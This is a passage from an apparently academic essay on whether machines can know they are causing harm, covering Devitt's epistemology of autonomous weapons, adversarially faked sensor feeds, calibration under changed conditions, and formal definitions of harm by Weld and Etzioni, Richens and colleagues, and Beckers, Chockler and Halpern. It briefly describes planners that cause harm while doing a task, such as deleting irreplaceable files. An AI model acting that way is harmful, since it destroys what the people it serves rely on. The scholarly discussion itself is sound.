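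People who attribute knowledge to an AI system also tend to blame it, whether or not they mean the attribution literally. *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) used a similar fertiliser story to test whether people blame an AI system because they think it capable of guilty states of mind. Participants attributed mental states to the system more, and blamed it more, the more cognitively sophisticated they took it to be. The same research team ran both experiments with nearly the same story, so the second gives the first only limited independent support. Stuart and Kneer also cite other research which found that the more people blame an AI system, the less they blame its owners, users and designers.

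One result in the potato study points the other way. People blamed the robot less when the pollution had made people ill than when the rain had washed it away, and in both harmful endings they blamed it less than the human or the company. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when the damage is real, people look for a human to hold responsible. When Jarvis knew and people fell ill, participants were also somewhat less willing to agree that the robot had known than that the human had (p = .027). The broader analysis showed no reliable interaction of this kind for knowledge, so that difference may be noise. If it is real, some people readily say that a machine knows about a harm before it happens, but become more reluctant to say so once someone has to take the blame.

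## Setting a standard for knowledge

Even if the robot that turns aside from a simulated fall believes that someone would fall, its belief could be false, or true by accident, and so fall short of the "knowledge" that Wallach and Allen asked for. Philosophers disagree about what a belief needs to count as knowledge. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) applies their main answers to weapons that select their own targets. She wants designers and reviewers to be able to judge whether a weapon knows enough to justify what it does, but she doesn't argue for or against such weapons.

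Most of her examples are about distinguishing civilians from combatants. A hypothetical case about hospitals includes numbers, which makes the answers easier to compare.

### A detector that looks for hospitals

A weapon operates in a district of 1,000 buildings, 10 of them hospitals. Its detector catches 95% of hospitals and wrongly flags 5% of the other buildings. On average, it sorts the district like this:

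| | Flagged as a hospital | Cleared as "no hospital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Other buildings | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The half means that the detector would miss about one hospital in every two such districts. When it clears a building, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the building is a hospital anyway:

(0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.99) = 0.0005 / 0.941 ≈ 0.05%

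The chance that a cleared building is a hospital is therefore 0.5 in 941, or about one in 1,900 (0.05%), which looks excellent. A patient in one of the hospitals would instead ask how likely the detector is to clear a hospital, and that chance is 5%. Both figures are correct. The 0.05% is so small largely because only 1% of the buildings are hospitals.

### Justified true belief

On the traditional account, knowledge is justified true belief. In Devitt's version, a combatant knows that a person is a civilian if the person is a civilian and the combatant believes it and is justified in believing it. To show what justification adds, she describes a combatant who sees the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières helping someone and concludes that the person is a civilian. The charity helps fighters too, so if the conclusion is true, the combatant was only lucky.

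By this standard, the weapon usually knows that a cleared building isn't a hospital. The belief is true for an average of 940.5 of the 941 cleared buildings, and the evidence for it is strong. When the belief is false, the weapon doesn't know, but the detector's output is the same, so no machine can check whether it has knowledge and act only if it does. An engineer can only require evidence strong enough that the machine usually has knowledge when it acts.

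Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that even a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge, and few epistemologists now disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001). In Devitt's military example, a combatant in a tank is aiming at a building that she may lawfully attack. Her surveillance feed, which has been reliable, shows people walking in front of it. An adversary has taken over the feed and faked the people to stop her from firing, but by coincidence, real civilians are walking past at that moment. Her belief that civilians are there is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge.

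Nobody gets hurt in Devitt's example, but the same kind of luck matters in practice. In the reverse case, a fake feed shows an empty street, the street happens to be empty, and an autonomous weapon fires. Its log records a correct judgement. A few dozen lucky results like this would raise the weapon's measured accuracy without making it any better at detecting people.

The same thing can happen without an enemy. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) describes software agents in which one component generates a claim and the rest of the system then treats it as an observation. If "no civilians in the area" enters a weapon's records this way, it may be true, but it is not based on any observation of the area.

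### Whether the belief would change with the facts

Robert Nozick's remedy was that a person knows something only if their belief tracks the truth, so that they would believe it if it were true and wouldn't if it were false. The combatant in the tank fails this test because she would have believed civilians were there even if the street had been empty. Devitt concludes that because adversaries will try to deceive autonomous weapons, designers must work hard to ensure that the weapons' beliefs track reality.

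Nozick would ask whether the weapon would still believe "no hospital" about a cleared building if the building were a hospital. It would in 5% of the cases that matter, so its belief fails to track the truth in those cases, even though its credence is almost never wrong.

A second weapon, with no detector, shows that tracking and credence differ. It operates in a district where about one building in 1,900 is a hospital, and it classifies every building as a non-hospital. Its chance of being wrong about any given building is the same 0.05%, but it would clear every hospital.

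*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) makes the same comparison with lottery tickets. Someone who holds a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and hasn't heard the result, doesn't know that it lost. Someone else holds a ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance and doesn't find its number among the winners in the newspaper. Allowing for misprints, the chance that this ticket won is also one in a million, yet its owner does know that it lost, because the newspaper would most probably have printed its number if it had won.

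Because the definition includes the words "most probably", the weapon meets it, since its detector would flag a hospital 95% of the time. The definition can't settle whether that rate is good enough for a weapon.

It also matters which hospitals the detector misses. Suppose they are all emergency clinics in converted schools, and the district has 50 school buildings. Tracking, in Nozick's sense, then holds perfectly for other buildings but fails completely for an ordinary school, because if the school were a hospital, it would be the kind the detector misses. The chance that a cleared school is a hospital is about 1%, twenty times the district average. A weapon that assigns 0.05% to every cleared building therefore understates the chance for schools and overstates it for other buildings.

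Enoch and colleagues don't think that courts should care about tracking for its own sake. They defend the law's suspicion of bare statistics by pointing to the incentives that such evidence gives people. Similarly, hospital staff can protect themselves from a weapon designed to detect red crosses by painting one on the roof, but they can do nothing about a weapon that relies on hospitals being rare.

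Most epistemologists reject tracking as a general requirement for knowledge because it has odd results. Under a tracking requirement, George knows that he has hands, since he would notice if he didn't. But he can't know that he isn't a handless victim of a demon who makes him believe he has hands, because if he were, he would still believe he wasn't. Similarly, a drone with a working camera might know that a street is empty without knowing that nobody has faked the picture. That combination sounds absurd in a theory of knowledge, but it would be useful in a safety review because it identifies what still needs protecting.

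Ernest Sosa proposed replacing tracking with safety, which requires that the belief be true in all nearby situations in which the person holds it. The detector can pass this test more easily, because the test considers cleared buildings instead of hospitals, and very few cleared buildings are hospitals. But the result depends heavily on which situations count as nearby. If they include the converted school around the corner, a single miss is enough for the detector to fail.

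### Reliable processes and skilled ones

Reliabilists hold that a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain why the process is reliable. Devitt finds this view attractive for weapons that run on neural networks, because testers can measure how often a network is right even when its developers can't explain a particular decision.

Reliability is hard to measure. The detector classifies 950 of the 1,000 buildings correctly, while a broken detector that clears every building would classify about 990 correctly. By overall accuracy, the broken one is more reliable. *Beyond transparency* (2025), which applies reliabilism to algorithms, adopts the philosopher William Alston's condition that an instrument should do well "over an appropriate range of cases". If the appropriate range is hospitals, the broken detector gets every case wrong. But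 someone has to choose the range, and reliabilism provides no method for choosing it.

Even a reliable method can produce a belief that is true only by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Barn County, where somebody has lined the road with fake barn fronts. Henry drives through, happens to look at the only real barn, and believes that it is a barn. His eyesight is reliable and his belief is true, but most people wouldn't say that he knows. A drone would be in the same situation if an army set out inflatable missile launchers and the drone happened to identify the only real one.

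In Sosa's own theory, which Devitt prefers, knowledge requires skill. He compares a belief to an archer's shot. The shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it hits because of that skill. A skilled archer whose arrow hits only because of a gust of wind has made an accurate and adroit shot, but not an apt one. Sosa calls apt belief "animal knowledge", which requires no reflection. "Reflective knowledge" adds an understanding of where the belief came from and how far to trust it.

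When the working detector clears a bakery because it looked for signs of a hospital and found none, the weapon has a good claim to animal knowledge. The broken detector clears the same bakery without any skill, so its correct answer is not knowledge. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies this distinction to language models and argues that their answers can be accurate without being apt. For reflective knowledge, the weapon would also need some grasp of its own weaknesses and when they apply, for example that it tends to miss clinics in schools and that the building in front of it is a school.

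Reflection also matters in deciding whether to act. In *the virtue epistemologist*, an interview by Marshall, Sosa describes Diana, an expert archer who takes a long shot in the dark while drunk. Even if her skill lets her hit the target, she chose the shot badly. A weapon that correctly clears a building through thick smoke makes much the same mistake.

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith objects that reflecting on a belief doesn't make it more reliable, so reflective knowledge isn't better on that account. For machines, whether reflection improves reliability depends on what they use to check. If two sensors each miss one hospital in twenty, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same hospital only once in 400 times. If the weapon just processes the same picture again, the second check may add nothing.

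### Degrees of belief

All of these standards treat belief as something a machine either has or lacks. Bayesian epistemology instead uses credence, a degree of belief that the machine revises as evidence comes in. Devitt recommends this approach because sensors rarely provide certainty, and because credences fit into decision theory, which an agent can use to choose what to do when it isn't sure.

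A building that the detector has flagged has a 9.5 in 59 chance, about 16%, of being a hospital. A machine that considered only what it knew could truthfully conclude that it didn't know the building was a hospital, but attacking on that basis would be monstrous. Wallach and Allen asked for a machine that is cognisant of "possible" harmful consequences, which include a 16% chance of destroying a hospital.

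It makes sense to demand more evidence for a belief that nobody will get hurt than for a belief that somebody might. A modest credence that somebody will get hurt should be enough to stop the weapon, and it should continue only when there is something close to knowledge that nobody will.

Credence works less well as a standard for the cleared buildings. The weapon with a detector and the weapon without one have the same credence, 0.05%, and if they also have the same goals and no chance to look again, then under decision theory both should act the same way. A Bayesian can answer that the two weapons would have had different beliefs about a hospital, and that a designer choosing between them would buy the detector. This is a good answer, but it reintroduces tracking at the design stage.

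### Knowing how

Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. A person can know that hospitals are protected places without being able to recognise one from the air. Devitt thinks that many of an autonomous weapon's abilities, such as following an incoming missile, are best understood as know-how. A reviewer can assess these by observing the weapon in many simulated situations, without looking for stored facts.

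This is a sensible way to test a weapon, but know-how alone doesn't make a machine cognisant of harm. A network could learn to avoid hospitals almost perfectly without any internal state that represents a hospital or anyone being hurt. It would protect patients better than a weapon that stores the rule and can't apply it. But it would lack the representation of harm that Wallach and Allen require in addition to know-how, so an investigator couldn't find out after a failure what harm it had predicted.

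### Devitt's three designs

Devitt imagines three systems based on these theories. AS1v follows virtue epistemology, the family of theories that includes Sosa's, and acts only when it knows. AS2b follows Bayesian epistemology and acts whenever its credences make the action rational, even if it lacks knowledge. AS3bv uses credences for low-risk actions but requires knowledge for high-risk ones.

Devitt's example of AS1v is the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range. In automatic mode, the gun checks whether an object is approaching, can manoeuvre to hit the ship, and has a speed between set limits. Devitt says only offensive weapons could meet the gun's criteria. The criteria she lists would also seem to fit a friendly aircraft flying fast towards the ship, so the gun's safety must depend partly on who else is in the area. Since no machine can inspect its beliefs for truth, "acts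 only when it knows" has to mean "acts only where people have found it to be extremely competent". AS1v would probably never receive permission to attack buildings in the district.

AS2b could be a supply vehicle that predicts how nearby objects will move and chooses a route with a low risk of collision. That seems reasonable for a vehicle on a restricted site, but with weapons, small risks add up. If a fleet of AS2b weapons attacked 20,000 buildings cleared for attack, with a 0.05% risk of hitting a hospital each time, it would hit about ten hospitals on average. Devitt expects people to demand far more competence from such a weapon than from a soldier, because thousands of copies can share the same fault.

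AS3bv is a drone that navigates and classifies what it sees by credence. Before it targets anyone, it switches to the stricter standard of reflective knowledge, with whatever human input the law requires. Devitt favours this design, and it fits the difference between stopping and continuing. Her real-life example, the Tomahawk cruise missile, is weaker. The missile compares the terrain below with stored maps and corrects its course, but that isn't the same as adopting a stricter standard before a strike.

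The design also has a gap, because switching standards gives the drone no new evidence about a building it has already classified by the looser one. If the stricter standard only requires a higher credence, the cleared building will still pass, since 99.95% is above almost any threshold a designer might choose. For the switch to make a difference, the drone has to determine how often it would clear a hospital that looked like this building. For a school building in the example, it always would, so the drone should then use another sensor, consult a list of protected sites or ask a person.

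### From the trial to the battlefield

The figures in the hospital example presumably came from trials, and an adversary's battlefield may not resemble those trials. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of a rifle that may almost never jam in a laboratory, sometimes jam in a swamp and jam more often in a sandy desert. It recommends asking whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task in the hands of a particular user. Even perfect consistency may not prevent harm to civilians. Anti-radiation missiles home in on the strongest radio source, and most of them can't tell a military source from a civilian one. If both are present, a missile may hit the civilian source while behaving exactly as the tests predicted.

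The 0.05% figure is especially sensitive to how common hospitals are. The weapon will consider only buildings that look like military headquarters, and a hospital with generators, aerials and constant traffic may look like one. If 100 out of every 1,000 candidates are hospitals, the chance that a cleared building is a hospital rises to 5 in 860, or about 0.6%. That is eleven times the figure from the trials, even though the detector works just as well as before.

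The detector can also get worse. If, in the original district, there is a 10% chance that smoke or a faked feed is making the detector clear everything, the chance of clearing a hospital rises from 5% to 14.5%. But the credence that a cleared building is a hospital rises only from 0.05% to 0.15%, which would not alarm an operator watching that number.

Researchers have studied part of this problem under the name of calibration. A well-calibrated system is, for example, right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier work by Ovadia and colleagues, who found that calibration gets worse under changed conditions even where accuracy partly holds up. AS2b would then be acting on confidence figures that no longer match how often it is right, as its designers assume they do.

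Calibration under changed conditions has improved somewhat since then. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on realistic changes, such as images from a different hospital scanner or a new location. Models adapted from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Combining several models also helped. But improving calibration under changed conditions often worsened it under normal ones, and recent methods designed for such changes weren't necessarily much better than simpler methods.

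*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports more optimistic results: current models had lower calibration error on a very difficult set of images than on ordinary ones, while older models had higher error. This is encouraging, although a model that was underconfident on the ordinary images could get the same result just by making more mistakes. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) presents a method with lower calibration error than most of the methods it was compared with, at every level of image corruption tested. Those corruptions were artificial, and Roschewitz and colleagues warn that findings from artificial changes don't always hold for realistic ones.

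An enemy would look for the change that does the most damage, whereas changes in hospital scanners aren't meant to fool anyone. Even perfect calibration wouldn't make the weapon's estimates track the truth. If 1% of the buildings in a district are hospitals, a machine that assigns every building a 1% chance of being one is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish hospitals from other buildings.

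This objection applies to all of Devitt's designs. It applies least to AS1v, because a gun that fires only at fast objects approaching a ship faces less varied conditions than a drone over a city. Devitt, now named Conroy, still holds this view. In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Conroy (2024) told a Red Cross conference that machine-learning systems can be very unreliable, but that people can make autonomous weapons highly reliable "in a narrow range of lawful behaviours". Her example was again the Phalanx. AS3bv could do better than AS2b if it tracked how far its surroundings differed from those in its trials, but that estimate would also depend on sensors that an enemy can attack.

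### What a thermometer lacks

A good thermometer is very reliable, but hardly anyone thinks it knows the temperature. The philosopher David Armstrong nevertheless used a thermometer reading as a model for knowledge, as UC Davis' *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7* mention. One can reply that thermometers have no beliefs, but someone who accepts McCarthy's view that a thermostat can believe the room is too cold can't say the same of thermostats. On simple reliabilism, a working thermostat with that belief knows the room is too cold whenever it is.

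Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp is a harder case, because he certainly has beliefs. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Truetemp's head that gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. He has no idea why he has these thoughts and never checks them. One day he thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer says Truetemp doesn't know this. *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties* defends reliabilism by arguing that the story leaves out so much that readers fill in false assumptions about his situation.

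The disagreement is about whether a believer needs some view of its own reliability. Internalists say that a belief's justification must be available within the believer's mind, while externalists accept facts outside it, such as a good track record. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that chatbots increasingly meet reliabilist criteria for knowledge but fail internalist ones. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) sets a similar limit in Sosa's terms. Results that pass only between machines reach at most animal knowledge, and for anything higher, "someone has to hold a perspective" on them. Devitt is more hopeful, suggesting that a future weapon might achieve reflective knowledge through layered Bayesian models, whose higher layers represent general principles that constrain the lower ones.

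Lack of experience doesn't explain what is wrong with the thermometer, at least on the traditional account. *Can AI Know?* (2024) is at least right that the usual definition of knowledge doesn't mention conscious experience, and that anyone who thinks machines can't know because they feel nothing will have to change the definition.

One could also say that the knowledge belongs to the person reading the thermometer. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines a person as justified in accepting a system's output if, and only if, the system is reliable for the task. This definition works for a detector that advises an officer, but not for a weapon that has lost contact with its operators, because nobody is there to accept the output.

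Fred Dretske asked what an animal would gain from a justification if it had inherited a perfectly reliable way of forming beliefs. A frog that never left its pond might gain nothing. But a weapon operates outside the environment it was designed for, and a justification would let it stop when its beliefs are no longer reliable. A thermometer can't do this. If it is left in a cup of tea, someone who wants to know the temperature of the room will read the temperature of the tea, with no sign that anything is wrong.

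Devitt describes a drone that normally identifies targets with its own camera, a human operator and separate intelligence. She writes that if it loses communications and has only the camera, it may no longer have sufficient justification and may have to withdraw. An engineer can test for this by cutting the drone's link in a trial and seeing whether it turns back. The test doesn't require deciding whether Mr Truetemp knows the temperature.

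## Defining the harm to be foreseen

The hospital example didn't need a definition of "harm", because nobody disputes that bombing a hospital harms the patients. In other cases, people disagree about whether an action harmed anyone, and a machine needs a definition for those cases.

### Conditions the machine must leave alone

One way to define harm is to list the changes a machine must not make. Inspired by Asimov, Weld and Etzioni (1994) did this in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* for planners, which are programs that search for a series of actions to achieve a goal. In one of their examples, a robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In another, a program told to free up disk space deletes irreplaceable files.

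They gave the planner two kinds of constraint. Under "dont-disturb", it may never make a listed condition false. The constraint for the disk is:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

A dont-disturb constraint can require that, for every f, either a tape copy exists or f is still a file, so the planner may delete a file only if there is a copy on tape. Under a restore constraint, the planner may break a condition while it works but should restore it before it finishes. For example, it may decompress a file to search it, but should then compress it again. A dont-disturb constraint takes priority over the user's orders, which take priority over a restore constraint.

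Before adding an action to its plan, the planner checks the action's effects against every dont-disturb constraint. If deleting a file would break one, the planner can copy the file to tape first, or drop the deletion and look for another way to free up space. It represents a loss that hasn't happened and changes its plan to avoid it, which is much of what Wallach and Allen asked for fifteen years later.

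Weld and Etzioni credited earlier planning research with precursors of both constraints. They explicitly assumed that their planner has complete and correct information, that its actions have predictable effects, and that nothing changes except through those actions. The last assumption makes the starting state a fair standard of comparison, because the planner must have caused any difference at the end. The starting state is no longer a fair standard when other things change too. A care robot's patient may be weaker in the evening than in the morning and still be better off than she would have been without the robot. Later definitions therefore compare the outcome with what would have happened otherwise.

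### Worse off than otherwise

Under the counterfactual comparative account in philosophy, an action harms someone if and only if she would have been better off on balance had nobody performed it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes this as the most widely accepted definition of harm. The account has some well-known difficulties.

In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him. He would have been no better off, so the account implies that the heart attack didn't harm him. This is the problem of pre-emption, in which one cause produces an outcome just before another would have.

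The account also treats failing to benefit someone as harm. If Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than if he had received them, but hardly anyone would say Batman harmed him.

Choosing a baseline is another problem. Leaving no tip has the same financial effect on a waiter in the United States as on one in a European country where nobody expects a tip. Yet many people would say it harms only the American waiter, whose income depends on tips.

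Bradley concluded that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that people should replace it with better-behaved concepts. Engineers will find that hard to do while lawmakers keep using the word. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* counts more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law, and quotes the Commission's report that stakeholders wanted a definition.

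### Causes, utilities and defaults

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern keep the concept but use a better test of causation and add a standard for how well off a person should be. They start from a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. Someone can set one variable by hand and recalculate the rest to see what would have happened. Each outcome o has a utility u(o) between 0 and 1 for the person concerned, and the model includes a default utility d, such as the utility of being alive and well. An action x harms the person if:

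- H1: u(o) < d, so the actual outcome is below the default.
- H2: doing x rather than some alternative x′ caused o rather than a better outcome o′.

To test for causation in H2, one switches x to x′, optionally holding other variables at their actual values, and checks whether o′ follows.

This last permission solves the problem of pre-emption, which arises in their example of a military drone. The drone detects two camps close together, one holding refugees and the other holding rebels who are about to kill every refugee. It can't tell the camps apart. It considers only the refugees' expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities, and it bombs a camp, which turns out to be the refugees'. They would have died anyway, but it seems clear that the drone harmed them.

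The three sketch this case and work through the equations for Batman's, which has the same structure. Applied to the refugees, the equations are:

S = B (the bomb kills them if the drone bombs their camp)
K = R and not S (the rebels kill them if they are ready to attack and the refugees are still alive)
D = S or K (they are dead if either has killed them)

Here B and R are both true. If we switch B to false and recalculate everything, the rebels kill the refugees and D is still true, so by the simple comparison the bombing did no harm. But K was in fact false, because the rebels killed nobody. If we keep K false and switch B to false, D becomes false. The bombing therefore caused the deaths, and it harmed the refugees because being dead is worse than the default of being alive.

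The other main example is an autonomous car on a highway that will hit a stationary car within 8 seconds. The system's rules allow the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to react to an alert, so the autonomous car steers into the safety fence. Bob is injured, but less severely than he would have been in the collision. The model gives him a utility of 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car. If we hold fixed that he didn't hit the stationary car, and undo the swerve, he is unhurt. H1 and H2 are both satisfied, so the autonomous car harmed him.

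The manufacturer can reply that doing nothing would have been worse for Bob. A further condition covers this:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would really have happened under x′.

An action that also satisfies H3 is strictly harmful. The swerve doesn't satisfy H3, because 0.5 is more than 0. But Bob claims that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without getting hurt. If the model includes alerting him as a third option, and he is right that he could have avoided injury, the swerve satisfies H3 and the car strictly harmed him.

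The definition doesn't settle the argument between Bob and the manufacturer, but it shows that they disagree about which options belong in the model. If the car's list of options doesn't include an alert, the car can't foresee that swerving would be strictly harmful, however good its predictions are. A manufacturer could make a machine look less harmful by giving it fewer alternatives to consider.

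### Harm as an amount

The conditions above judge an action whose outcome is known. A machine that has to choose beforehand needs an estimate of how much harm to expect from each action. Richens and colleagues start from a default action instead of a default utility. For a medicine, the default might be giving no treatment. The harm of an action is the expected value of:

max(0, utility under the default action − utility under the chosen action)

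The maximum prevents gains for some people from cancelling out losses for others. Suppose that half of all patients with a disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so a system that maximises expected survival ranks them equally. But everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway, while treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered untreated. Richens and colleagues put these at 10% of all patients. They propose that the system maximise U − λh, where U is utility, h is harm and λ is the system's harm aversion.

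They also prove a general result about systems that don't do this. They call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. (The term has a different meaning in H3.) If the person's preferences depend at all on outcomes, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which maximising that person's expected utility can select a strictly harmful action. Retraining the system in the changed environment doesn't prevent this. A further theorem extends the result to every objective that depends only on what actually happens, including rewards learned from human feedback.

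The result is correct, but it proves only that such an environment exists, not that any particular machine will encounter it. If a system maximises the person's own expected utility, its choice can be strictly harmful under the definition only when a less harmful action has the same expected utility, since no action can have a higher one. The system could avoid such choices by breaking ties in favour of less harm, but it would still have to estimate harm to do so.

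Near-ties are a more practical worry. For example, Richens and colleagues applied their measure to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, which other researchers had fitted to clinical trial data. They found that a dose slightly below the one with the greatest average benefit would reduce the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. A system that maximised expected utility would still choose the higher dose, accepting the extra harm to gain that 2%.

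Neither group calculates what the drone should do before it fires, but the calculation is simple. Let p be the probability that it has picked the rebels' camp, and let the refugees' survival have a utility of 1 and their death 0. The refugees will die if the drone holds fire, so bombing maximises their expected utility even if p is only 1%. Now suppose that holding fire is the default action and that harm includes only the bomb's direct effect on the refugees, ignoring that the rebels would have killed them. The expected harm of bombing is then 1 − p. With harm weighted by λ, bombing scores p − λ(1 − p) and holding fire scores 0, so the drone should bomb only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% when λ is 1 and 90% when λ is 9. The definition makes the drone more cautious, to a degree that depends on the λ someone chooses.

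Very small probabilities raise another problem. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, describe a driverless car with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash on each trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80% of the limit. Minimising expected harm favours the slower speed, but in their example most people want the faster car even when they know the figures. They show that the calculation matches this preference if it treats a probability of one in two million as zero. This weighting describes how people feel about their own driving, but it would be dangerous for a manufacturer to use. At the faster speed, its fleet would kill about one extra person in every two million trips without any car ever predicting a death.

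### Where the two definitions disagree

Beckers and colleagues calculate that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, whereas Richens and colleagues calculated 0% and 10%. Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with every alternative, so they count treatment 1 as harming the patients who die after it but would have survived treatment 2. They object that if the default is to treat nobody, a hospital that turns every patient away harms no one.

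Richens and colleagues reply that the default action is only a baseline and need not be the right thing to do, and that medicine normally judges a drug's harms against no treatment. A doctor who neglects a patient can be compared with one who follows the guidelines. This answer is reasonable, but it means somebody must choose a suitable baseline for each question.

Their counterexamples to the rival definition are more damaging. In one, a soldier is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot if he doesn't. The officer stays put, and the second sniper kills the soldier. The soldier would have died either way, but if we hold fixed that the first sniper didn't fire, a rescue attempt would have saved him, so the definition implies that the officer harmed him. This is a very odd result, even though holding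 a variable fixed gave the right answer about the refugees.

In another of their cases, Alice keeps her golf clubs, and Eve then robs Bob, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding a club. The robbery counts as harm only if the default utility is higher than the utility of being robbed, but then Alice also harmed Bob by keeping her clubs. The same problem arises with the drone. If the default for the refugees is being alive, holding fire also harms them whenever the bomb would have hit the rebels. That conclusion may be acceptable if someone sent the drone to protect the refugees, but not if it was only passing.

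The approach of Richens and colleagues has a corresponding weakness, which they themselves illustrate with two stories. In the first, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the first story, and many would say that she didn't in the second. Yet the two stories have the same causal model with different labels. To get both answers, a modeller has to count only the direct effect of the theft but the total effect of the shooting. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* criticizes this freedom to choose which effect to count because it lets a modeller tailor the result.

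A default action is more practical for a machine that must decide quickly, because checking every alternative and every set of variables to hold fixed can take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues expect most real models to be small enough for this check, but their rivals point out that it can't handle even the drug model, which has a continuous range of doses. An investigator reconstructing an accident has only a few variables to consider and several months to work, and so has time for the more thorough check.

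### Recent attempts to define harm for working systems

Researchers have since tried to make these definitions usable in systems that advise or act, and have found new problems. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, a reply to this line of research, show that comparing options two at a time can lead in a circle. They invent three ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis, an infection that hasn't yet made the patient ill:

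| | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die | 5/6 still have the latent infection |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop an infection that resists strong antibiotics | 1/2 are cured, with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop an infection that resists weak antibiotics | 1/6 are cured, without side effects |

The outcomes are ranked from worst to best as death, resistance to strong antibiotics, resistance to weak antibiotics, latent infection, cure with side effects and cure without side effects. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A hospital that started with no treatment and switched whenever a new drug helped at least as many patients as it harmed would therefore move to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though at least two-thirds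 of patients do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics.

Sawant and Stensrud conclude that it is better to compare average utilities, because those comparisons can't form a cycle. If the outcomes score from 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5. Their argument is effective against counting how many people do worse while changing the baseline at each step. It is less effective against Richens and colleagues, who measure the size of each loss and can keep one default throughout, so every option gets a single number. But a company that tests each version of its software only against the previous one changes the baseline every time.

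They also raise a problem of evidence, because nobody can observe how the same patient does both with and without a treatment. The 10% figure for treatment 2 assumes that the patients it kills were as likely as other patients to recover on their own. If it kills only patients who would have died anyway, the figure is 0%, and if it kills only those who would have recovered, it is 20%. A trial would have the same results in every case, so testers can't use it to count how many of the dead would have lived without the treatment, the way they can count the hospitals that a detector misses.

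*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nevertheless builds such a count into systems that learn by trial and error. Its harm rate is the proportion of people who do worse under an action than they would have under an alternative, even though the action is better on average. This would alert a designer to a policy that helps most people but leaves a minority worse off, but estimating it presents the same difficulty with evidence.

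*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) relies on people to describe a harmful event in ordinary language rather than define it mathematically. The system may consider several interpretations of the description to be cautious. A guardrail then estimates how much releasing a prediction, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of the event, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the event's probability. It blocks the prediction if the increase reaches a set threshold. On this scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 91%, so the guardrail is sensitive to small risks of disaster.

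The wording of the event then has to determine which harms count as caused by the system. Suppose a drone had a similar guardrail, and some refugees would die even if it held fire. If the event was "the refugees die", bombing them couldn't raise its probability, so the guardrail would allow the attack. The guardrail could block the same attack if the event was "a bomb from this drone kills refugees".

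### Whether the number means harm to the machine

Searle would object that only the machine's designers interpret the number these definitions produce as harm. This is a strong objection to a bare danger score, like the ones Winfield's robot gives to its simulated outcomes. A score of 7 doesn't show who would get hurt, or whether they would have been hurt anyway.

The car's causal model contains more than that. It has separate variables for the fence, the stationary car and Bob's condition, and equations for how Bob's condition would change if the car acted differently. If someone applied McDermott's test and renamed all the variables, the model would still distinguish an injury the car causes from one it fails to prevent. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) goes further and defines the harm an agent expects in terms of the agent's own internal model and a baseline decision.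 Under such a definition, designers could be mistaken about what harm their machine expects, so that expectation wouldn't have meaning only for them.

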